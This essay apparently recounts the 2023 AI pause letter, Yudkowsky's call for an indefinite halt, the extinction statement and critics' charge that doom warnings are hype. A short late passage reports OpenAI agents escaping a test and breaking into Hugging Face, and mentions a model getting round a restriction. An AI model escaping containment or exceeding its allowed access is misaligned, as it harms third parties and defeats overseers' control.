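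The signatories wanted everyone to stop together because they saw an "out-of-control race". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the companies would probably like a pause but feel pressure from competitors. If two companies would both rather stop than race, but neither wants to stop alone, each will keep going unless it can check that the other has stopped, so a verifiable pause could work. If each would rather race even after the other has stopped, somebody also has to enforce the pause, which is presumably why the letter mentions governments.

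The letter presents the risks as four questions: whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda and untruth; automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones; develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"; and risk losing control of civilisation. It says "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions. The letter does not use the word "extinction", and it ends by looking forward to a long "AI summer" in which everyone benefits from the systems that already exist.

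The letter's footnotes are just as mixed. They include Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but the first work they cite is a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Bender and Gebru both rejected the letter, Bender because she considered it hype.

OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the leading companies to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories answered, "We agree. That point is now." But they did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute later suggested measuring power by the total computation used in training and pausing anything above some threshold. The proposal was sensible, but OpenAI had kept GPT-4's figure secret, so outsiders could only estimate the threshold.

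The institute also admitted that writing and agreeing on proper rules would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped that the pause, or even the call for one, would create the political will to finish that work. It cited as a precedent the halt to some genetic-engineering experiments before biologists met at Asilomar in 1975.

### Real and false signatures

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. The letter is dated 22 March but became public on 28 March, after somebody shared it on social media while it was still under embargo.

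By then pranksters had added false signatures. According to Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared at the top of the list before the embargo ended. Altman's name was especially misleading because it suggested that he was asking his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then reappeared, along with the rapper Ja Rule's. VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that other impostors signed as Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president. The institute stopped adding names to the public list until it had caught up on checking them. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that they didn't trust the list at all.

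Counts of the signatures also vary. Business Insider reported 1,125 in the first days, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 on 31 March. By late May a figure of more than 50,000 was circulating, but in 2026 the Future of Life Institute's page showed 31,810. The institute says that it confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review every name it publishes. The larger figure probably includes signatures that failed these checks.

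The best-known signatures were real, including those of Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bengio's institute, Mila, confirmed his in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed, but nobody from OpenAI did. A few signatories qualified their support almost at once. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, said that the letter wasn't perfect but "the spirit is right". Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, wrote that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea.

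### What the signatories told two students

In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT, the students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) tried to find out how common such reservations were. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, and then nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT, since those people were likely to see the message. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 people, and the rest filled in a long or a short questionnaire. The participants came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. All of them approved the way the paper presented their views.

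Almost none of the participants had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he had neither expected nor hoped for one and doubted that any other signatory expected it. Several participants liked the idea. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". Others did not want the pause they had called for. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and his colleague Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

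They signed mostly to get attention. Some hoped to give companies an excuse for being careful, which Reiner called "cover". Others were thinking of governments. Alan Winfield, a British professor of robot ethics, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Many wanted the public to hear that specialists were worried. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders, including some from industry, said AI was too important to leave to the free market. All the participants agreed that companies were developing AI too fast, and none wanted to leave its development entirely to the market.

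The signatories had different fears about AI. Struckman and Kupiec report that only a few of those they interviewed shared the institute's concern with existential risk, and that a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was an exception. He thought nobody should build a powerful AI with even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Most interviewees brought up lost jobs. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, worried about criminals who clone a voice and demand ransom for a kidnapping that never happened. Phillip Isola of MIT was most worried about AI in war. Winfield was angry about the low pay and lack of psychological support for the Kenyan workers who screen disturbing posts for Meta. Gebru had attacked the letter for ignoring workers in much the same position.

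A worry that came up across most of these topics was that nobody, including the companies, understood why the models behaved as they did. This worry reminded Andrew Barto, who helped found reinforcement learning, of Norbert Wiener's warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose. Winfield called the release of such systems "bad engineering".

The study has serious limits, some of which Struckman and Kupiec list themselves. Nobody had reviewed the paper, and they described the sample as "exceptionally small". The text mostly uses phrases such as "almost none" and "very few" to describe how common a view was. It also quotes a retired Microsoft executive who had not signed. The institute had invited the early signatories personally, so they may have little in common with the tens of thousands who found the form online. People who were willing to explain themselves to two students may also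 have had more reservations than the rest. If extinction was the main worry of 5 of the 37 who answered, but of half of the 106 who did not, it would have been the main worry of 58 of the 143, or about 41%. There is no particular reason to think that those who did not answer differed this much, but the study does not rule it out.

Readers can also take the finding too far, because a person can sign a letter out of concern about propaganda or jobs and still think that extinction is a serious possibility. MIT News quotes a *Wired* article on the study as saying that relatively few signatories "were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity". That is a fair summary if "looming" means close. Vardi told the students that doomsday was not upon us, but added that he wasn't saying whether it was coming. Barto signed the extinction statement a month after his interview.

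### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replied to the letter in TIME on 29 March. He respected the people who had signed and thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but he had not signed because they were "asking for too little". The letter was about AI that competes with people, whereas he was concerned with what happens once AI is cleverer than people, a line he thought a company might cross without noticing. He believed the most likely result of building such a machine under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

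He argued that six months was too short. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to GPT-4, and he thought making a superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. Scientists normally learn from failed attempts, but he believed nobody would survive this failure to try again. He also saw no plan. OpenAI intended to have a future AI work out how to make AI safe, and he thought that just hearing this should make a sensible person panic.

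He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big computer clusters, track every specialised AI chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the limit over the years as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought the others should be willing to bomb it, even at "some risk of nuclear exchange".

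Some readers accused him of calling for violence, and some thought he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He answered both charges on Twitter over the next two days. He wrote that all laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that he had only been honest about the force his own treaty would require. He distinguished lawful force by states from violence by individuals, which he did not endorse. He said he had meant that countries should destroy the datacentre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He thought they should announce this well in advance, since wars start when governments misjudge what others will fight over. He conceded that striking a country that had signed nothing would be extraordinary, though Israel had bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

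He was right that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. But he had written that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, so his critics had some basis for the connection.

Whether the proposal is monstrous or prudent depends almost entirely on the probability of doom. Suppose an airstrike removes the danger from a datacentre but carries a 10% risk of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. On average, the strike kills 5% of humanity. If the datacentre would otherwise have a 90% chance of killing everyone, the strike saves far more people, on average, than it kills. If the chance is 1%, the strike kills five times as many people, on average, as it saves. Someone who signed the pause letter out of concern about propaganda had no reason to accept Yudkowsky's conclusion. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to accept it either, and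 wrote that he expected everyone to die.

### Two texts in one story

The letter and Yudkowsky's article were published within about a day of each other. *TIME* carried a news report on the letter, Perrigo's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023), on the same date as Yudkowsky's article. Yudkowsky began his article by discussing the letter, so reporters had good reason to mention both, and some did so carefully. Business Insider reported that Yudkowsky thought the letter did not go far enough, and it distinguished his demands from those of the signatories.

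Other reports made it harder to separate the letter from Yudkowsky's position. At a White House briefing that week, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about an expert who said that everyone on Earth would die without an indefinite pause. The other reporters laughed, and Jean-Pierre complimented him on his delivery. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* first mentioned that a group of technology figures had published a letter demanding a pause, then described Doocy's questions as being about a "looming robot apocalypse". A reader could easily conclude that the group had predicted the apocalypse. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* explained that Yudkowsky wanted to go further than Musk and the other signatories, but this made his position sound like a stronger version of theirs, when many of them were worried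 about something else.

The trade publication Computing went further in a headline, *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*. The letter does not contain the word "doom".

### Why others declined

Most of the people who could have carried out a pause did not sign. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later said that a six-month moratorium would not help because only the people who agreed with it would stop. The whole world would have to stop, he argued, including China, and nobody could monitor whether it had. He also thought a long pause might make things worse. If AI development stopped for ten years but chips kept improving, a lone programmer might then be able to do at home what now takes a datacentre. In 2023, by contrast, there were only a few leading developers, and they all knew one another.

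Hassabis's point about chips is much stronger against Yudkowsky's proposal than against the letter's six-month pause. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, a dollar buys about 19% more after six months but 32 times as much after ten years. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated the problem, since he wanted countries to track chips and keep lowering the limit on computing power. Countries would have to keep this up for as long as the halt lasted.

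The signatories had a different difficulty, which was the length of the pause. The institute told people who worried about China that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That is probably true, but six months is also rather short for solving a hard scientific problem, and a longer pause would give both researchers and competitors more time. The institute could answer that six months was enough to start negotiating, and that a longer pause might include the competitors.

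Altman complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He denied an earlier version's claim that OpenAI was training GPT-5 and said the company would not do so for some time. LeCun wrote that he disagreed with the letter's premise. In May, after resigning from Google, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton explained why he had not signed. He had not wanted to criticise AI companies in public while he worked for one, and he thought that if Americans stopped, the Chinese would not. BCS, the British professional body for computing, called the pause unrealistic and said that it "played into the hands of bad actors", according to Fortune (2023).

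### What happened in the six months

No leading company announced a pause. At the end of May, Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* noted that nobody had put the moratorium into effect. If Altman was telling the truth about GPT-5, OpenAI was for a while doing roughly what the signatories wanted, but for its own reasons and with no outside check. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a rival to GPT-4.

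Musk was the most awkward signatory. In June he said that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to the pause (Mollman, 2023). In July he launched an AI company, xAI, which he had registered in Nevada about two weeks before the date on the letter. Critics could reasonably suspect that he wanted his competitors to wait while he caught up. According to Fortune, he said xAI would try to understand the universe and prevent human extinction. He had also helped found OpenAI because he feared what others would build, so xAI is as consistent with his record as with the critics' suspicion. The signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed shared his doubts about the pause.

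The letter did much better at attracting attention. Within days UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, urged governments to adopt its ethical rules for AI, and the institute later wrote that UNESCO had used the letter in doing so. In July seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House to have outside experts test their models before release, a voluntary and much weaker version of the audits the signatories had wanted. Nobody can say how much of this would have happened without the letter, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed politicians anyway. Reiner believed the companies had slowed down but admitted that it was impossible to know whether they would otherwise have rushed even faster.

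### Who signed what

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Meyer (2023) observed that many of the prominent people who had not signed the pause letter signed this statement. The table compares the two documents for 13 well-known people. The statement has hundreds of signatories and lists many of the most prominent near the top. "Not in first 50" means only that a person is not among the first 50 names.

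| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed |
| Elon Musk | Signed | Not in first 50 |
| Steve Wozniak | Signed | Not in first 50 |
| Gary Marcus | Signed | Not in first 50 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Did not sign | Signed |
| Sam Altman | Did not sign (false signature removed) | Signed |
| Dario Amodei | Did not sign | Signed |
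| Demis Hassabis | Did not sign | Signed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Did not sign | Not in first 50 |
| Yann LeCun | Did not sign (false signature removed) | Did not sign |
| Timnit Gebru | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Emily Bender | Did not sign | Did not sign |

It is hard to identify a single camp of doomers from the signatures. Defining the camp by the pause letter includes Marcus and Wozniak but leaves out Hinton and Yudkowsky. Defining it by the extinction statement includes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who were all racing to build the technology. Only Bengio and Russell clearly belong under both definitions. Signing both documents did not guarantee a shared outlook, since Mostaque did so while selling AI and doubting the pause.

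The signatories differ partly because the two texts were about different things. Those who signed in May agreed that the risk of extinction deserved serious attention, without committing to any action, while those who signed in March asked a few companies to stop work they were doing. Hassabis could agree that the risk was serious and still reject a pause, because he thought it would fail. Vardi could sign the March letter without taking a position on whether doomsday was coming. A pause would also have been expensive for Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and outsiders cannot tell how much this affected their judgement.

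A missing signature is even harder to interpret. Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter because he thought six months was far too short, while LeCun declined because he rejected the reasons for pausing at all.

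## The extinction statement of May 2023 and the charge that doom is hype

When Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned about AI in 2014, critics could answer that neither man worked in the field. That answer no longer applied in May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies most modern AI, left Google so that he could talk about the dangers. Four weeks later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of human extinction. Critics now complained that these people understood the technology but were exaggerating its power to sell it.

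### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton led the Toronto group behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. Google bought his small company the following year, and he worked part-time at Google for a decade. On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that he had resigned. He told the newspaper he used to think machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer thought so.

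His reasons were technical. He had built neural networks partly to find out how the brain works, and had assumed they would improve as they became more like it. GPT-4 made him suspect that they already learned better than brains do. He estimated that it had at most a trillion connections, compared with roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet it contained far more knowledge than any one person has. Copies of a digital model can also share what they learn. If a thousand copies are each trained on different documents, their developers can combine the resulting changes to the connections, so every copy learns from all the documents. People have to explain things to each other in sentences, which is much slower.

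The point about copying is hard to dispute. The comparison of connections is weaker, because GPT-4 needed more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, and a machine that learns more from much more material doesn't necessarily learn better. In 2015 Andrew Ng had argued that human-level AI was far off because translation programs also needed far more text than a person could read.

Hinton denied that he had resigned to criticise Google. He wrote on Twitter that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly. He also told the BBC that at 75 it was time to retire anyway, so he probably gave up less than the headlines implied. But he no longer had an employer to promote, which made his warnings harder to dismiss as marketing.

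### One sentence

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement on 30 May. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested using a single sentence. The signatories agreed only that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, thought a longer text could bury its main message and that "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). The pause letter had just drawn such objections, even from a signatory who disagreed with almost every line. The new statement contained no probability, date or policy, so someone who put the risk at 1% and wanted AI to go ahead could sign it alongside someone who put the risk at 50% and wanted AI stopped.

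The Center for AI Safety also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers worry about extinction, but each believes that only a few colleagues do. All 60 may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and their silence reinforces the false impression. A public list of signatories corrects that impression, but it cannot show how many researchers are unworried, because they have no statement to sign.

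Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories on the first day. They included over 100 professors of AI, as well as Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009. People from other fields signed too, including the Harvard constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Meyer asked McKibben why he would risk drawing attention away from the climate. He answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and still hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

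The heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, signed the statement. Their signatures made it harder for newspaper readers to think of AI pessimists as outsiders who wanted to hold the industry back. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". But the signatures also made pessimism look like something a company might find useful. Meyer suspected that the statement's lack of detail had attracted the executives, because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do.

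None of the three promised to stop. People in their position usually argue that somebody will build the technology anyway, so careful people should do it first. Altman made this argument privately long before he had a product, in a May 2015 email to Musk that became public through their later lawsuit. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The argument is coherent, but it makes the technology's danger a reason to build it, and several competitors can use it at once.

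### The counter-letter of July 2023

On 18 July 2023, the British computing body BCS published an open letter to "counter 'A.I. doom'". More than 1,370 people signed it, most of them in Britain, according to Taylor (2023), in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*. They said that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and that it would do a great deal of good if people got the "critical decisions" about it right. They wanted Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards for AI jobs, and called for a code of conduct, international collaboration and strong regulation.

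The condition about critical decisions weakens the denial considerably. Most pessimists also think AI could be wonderful if people made the right decisions, and they worry about what happens if people don't. BCS also had an interest of its own, since it awards professional qualifications in computing and its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage AI. This doesn't mean Parmar was insincere, but a critic who discounts Altman's signature because of what Altman sells should treat BCS the same way.

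### The present-harms critics

Another group rejected the warnings but was not optimistic about AI. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had led Google's AI ethics research team. In 2018 Gebru and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini had tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Gebru and Mitchell then joined Emily Bender and her student Angelina McMillan-Major in writing the paper on language models that the pause letter would later cite. Google's managers objected to the paper, and both women lost their jobs in the dispute that followed, a harsher consequence than Hinton faced for his warnings about AI. Google maintained that Gebru had resigned.

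Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023) answered the pause letter within three days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as marking synthetic images so people can recognise them. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, and they called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary. They blamed longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. They accused the signatories of ignoring worker exploitation, data theft, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do, and a say for the people most affected, such as artists and gig workers.

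They were too harsh in claiming that the letter addressed none of these harms. The letter's first question was about propaganda, and it objected to decisions by "unelected tech leaders". They were right that it contained nothing about exploited workers or stolen data. They also made a serious argument that describing a program as a mind encourages people to trust it and to blame it, when the blame belongs to the company that built it. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

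### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres tried to explain where the interest in superintelligence came from. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven beliefs and movements that they consider a single bundle:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, the wish to settle space and become new kinds of minds
- singularitarianism, the expectation of superhuman intelligence fairly soon
- cosmism, which is nearly the same as extropianism
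- rationalism, meaning the community around Yudkowsky
- effective altruism
- longtermism, which Torres once held and now considers dangerous.

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argued that the drive to build AGI is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement. Their term "TESCREAL bundle" covers both people who want AI as fast as possible and people who fear it. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists' and effective accelerationists' visions of the future are "more or less identical".

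Some of the history is sound. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon after, and both Yudkowsky and Bostrom began as transhumanists. The concept is useful, too. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an otherwise hostile essay, Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders would find strange, including that human minds are not special and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would similarly notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common.

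Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without caring for transhumanism. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has joked that he is apparently great friends with cosmists despite never having met one. Hinton and Bengio came to their worries through their own research on neural networks. An idea's origins also don't determine whether it is true. The eugenicists Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, for example, developed much of modern statistics, and their methods still work.

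According to Brennan, the real dispute is about facts. Whether people worry more about AI or the climate depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone within 30 years. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

The best argument in the TESCREAL paper is about testing and has little to do with eugenics. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays because they know what it is for and can count its mistakes, but they can't test an AGI in the same way, because its makers intend it to do everything and no list of tests covers everything. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks. Many pessimists would agree, since they also expect ordinary tests to miss what a general system might do.

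### Two sides of one coin

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works at Gebru's institute, made a simpler version of the claim in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin". In their view, both groups believe that AI is inevitable, will be autonomous and powerful, and will ultimately be good "if we play our cards right".

The description fits Altman, Amodei and Hassabis quite well. It fits Yudkowsky badly, because he would not ask governments to forbid something he thought was inevitable. He and the boosters agree that AI will be very powerful, which Bender and Hanna dispute, but he wants to stop it while the boosters want to profit from it.

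*The AI Con* also challenges the pessimists' priorities. In a passage quoted in the design magazine *Eye*, Bender and Hanna wrote that people who cared about humanity's future should be building support for cutting carbon emissions, but that they saw instead "a mad dash towards ever-larger models" that use more and more energy. This is a fair complaint about the companies, but a strange one to make about people who want them to stop racing to build larger models.

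Bender and Hanna repeated their view in September 2026, when a new round of warnings from inside the industry had frightened the public. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) offered a reading list to "the anxious and perplexed". They quoted the book's passage about the coin and another describing the evidence for the doomers' scenarios as "thin" or even nonexistent. They put "whistleblower" in quotation marks and complained that politicians who should know better were falling for Big Tech's story. Two months later, the description of *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, accused leading Democrats of courting "'AI safety' grifters".

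Yet in the same newsletter they wrote that a subculture in the industry "fervently believes" it is building a machine god. People who fervently believe something aren't lying when they say it, so the charge of hype has to mean more than dishonesty. It usually combines three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false: that the people giving the warnings profit from them, that the warnings overstate what AI can do, and that they draw attention away from present harm.

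### Who gains from the fear

A company might profit from fear of its own product, because an investor could reason that a machine powerful enough to wipe out humanity can also do an accountant's job. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour applied it to AI in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He accepted that the researchers who warned of extinction meant what they said, but he thought they were still telling investors that the work was supremely important.

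Most heads of the largest technology companies evidently thought that fear of AI was bad for business. If fear were good marketing, the companies that earn the most from AI should spread it the most. In late 2024 The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, compared what these men had said and found that only Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a reporter that AI was no different from a microwave oven, in a period when the company's value rose about eightfold. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg had invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want politicians to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

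The companies whose leaders did warn of extinction were newer and smaller, and they may have had more to gain from the warning. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. By November 2023 he thought humanity would not go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction. Amodei published a long essay on AI's benefits a month later, partly to shake off his reputation as a doomer. The two men talked less about doom as their companies found customers. The newsletter's explanation is that they had been sincere and then came under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. A reader replied that Altman's record was equally consistent with using fear to raise money and dropping it once it became inconvenient. The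 newsletter's author largely accepted that this was possible, and the public record fits both accounts.

The companies cannot have invented the argument. I. J. Good published his version in 1965, Yudkowsky had changed his mind by 2003, and Bostrom's book came out in 2014, all before there were commercially valuable chatbots to promote. But a company can still exploit an old argument. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it, and newspapers reported that it was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released it in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have been honest caution, but it also brought OpenAI a lot of publicity.

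Companies might also use fear to obtain regulation that suits them, which critics call regulatory capture. Two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI systems. Licensing can keep newcomers out, though he also said that the rules should spare small companies. But *TIME* reported in June 2023 that his company, OpenAI, had lobbied the European Union to make its AI Act less strict. SB 1047, a Californian bill from 2024, was a better test of the charge. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and accept some liability for catastrophes.

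| Head of company | On AI as a danger to humanity, by 2024 | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Had warned of extinction, then played it down | OpenAI opposed it |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Said humanity could at some point lose control of AI | Google opposed it |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Mostly dismissive | Meta opposed it |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Had warned of extinction | Anthropic asked for changes, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
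| Elon Musk, xAI | Had warned of extinction for a decade | Musk supported it |

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the rich companies and left their smaller rivals alone. If the big companies had been frightening people to get rules that hurt small competitors, this bill would not have served that purpose, and three of them fought it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI's record is the hardest to defend, because it welcomed regulation in general but resisted specific proposals. Musk and Amodei acted more or less consistently with their warnings.

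By 2026 Gebru was making a version of the charge that fits this record better. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards. Two days later she told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that the companies were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying for "self-policing" so that courts would not hold them liable under existing laws. If she is right, the companies want to avoid binding rules altogether. That is plausible, but one would expect the same of companies in almost any industry, including those that never mention extinction.

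Even a proven motive would only make a warning uninformative. If an executive would sign a statement about extinction whether or not the danger was real, his signature is no evidence either way. If an independent professor is 60% likely to sign when the danger is real and 20% likely when it isn't, her signature should raise a reader's estimate of the danger from, say, 10% to 25%. Without the executives, the extinction statement still has the signatures of more than 100 professors, though they read one another's work, so their signatures are weaker evidence than 100 independent opinions would be.

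### What the critics denied and what the machines did

In 2021 Bender, Gebru and their colleagues compared a language model to a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together by how often they co-occur, without understanding what they mean. In their reply to the pause letter, they put "human-competitive intelligence" in quotation marks and treated it as imaginary. Bender and Hanna made the same argument in *The AI Con*. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, summarises the book's view of AI as an elaborate autocomplete that regularly makes things up.

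This was a defensible description of how companies first train a language model, by having it predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, but it leaves out what they do afterwards. *"The AI Con" Con*, a blogger's review, objects that Bender and Hanna consider only the prediction stage and overlook the abilities that models gain from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums or programs. The training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, so the model learns methods that work and no longer just imitates what people tend to write.

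*The AI Con* went to press in late 2024, according to Eye, and advances in AI soon made it out of date. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A year later OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models where Mitchell was working when she signed the reply to the pause letter. The denial of 2023 was wrong about what such systems can do, though whether they understand anything is still debatable.

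The critics were right that AI makes mistakes, and capable systems can make dangerous ones. In the spring of 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship, and the chatbot falsely stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials discovered the error only after American aircraft had taken off for an operation to board the ship. Branko Marcetic retells the story, which CNN first reported, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He concludes that AI is dangerous because it is "flawed, error-ridden technology" that people rush into everything. But a system that is unreliable at some tasks can be very good at breaking into computers, so his explanation fits the ship but not the attack on Hugging Face, which worked.

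Critics also dispute what to call such behaviour. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney recommended Eryk Salvaggio's article "Models Don't Go Rogue", and Seymour argued in Jacobin that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. He described the model as a fixed function with no inner life and no persistence over time. He accused pessimists of calling a regular pattern in a model's output a goal, then treating that goal as a real cause that could produce further goals, such as staying switched on.

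Seymour is right about the model by itself, which calculates the next word from the words so far and keeps nothing afterwards. But companies now also sell agents, in which another program calls the model repeatedly, gives it the results of its earlier actions and saves its notes. Such an agent can persist for hours or days. It can also do harm without an inner life, just as a thermostat heats a house without one. Seymour's objection is stronger against long-range forecasts. The classic argument for catastrophe depends on lasting aims, and a model getting round a restriction in one test does not show that it will pursue the same aim a month later in different circumstances.

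### From great ability to catastrophe

Critics who are wrong about what AI can do may still be right about extinction. The catastrophe Yudkowsky describes requires very capable machines with the wrong goals, and people unable to correct them. Phillips, who wrote for a left-wing readership that mostly distrusted the warnings, argued that a person can find extinction implausible and still conclude that advanced AI is far more dangerous than the critics admit. He cited the governor of the Bank of England, who had no AI to sell and had warned of risks to the banking system. He also reminded readers that a real wolf comes at the end of the story of the boy who cried wolf.

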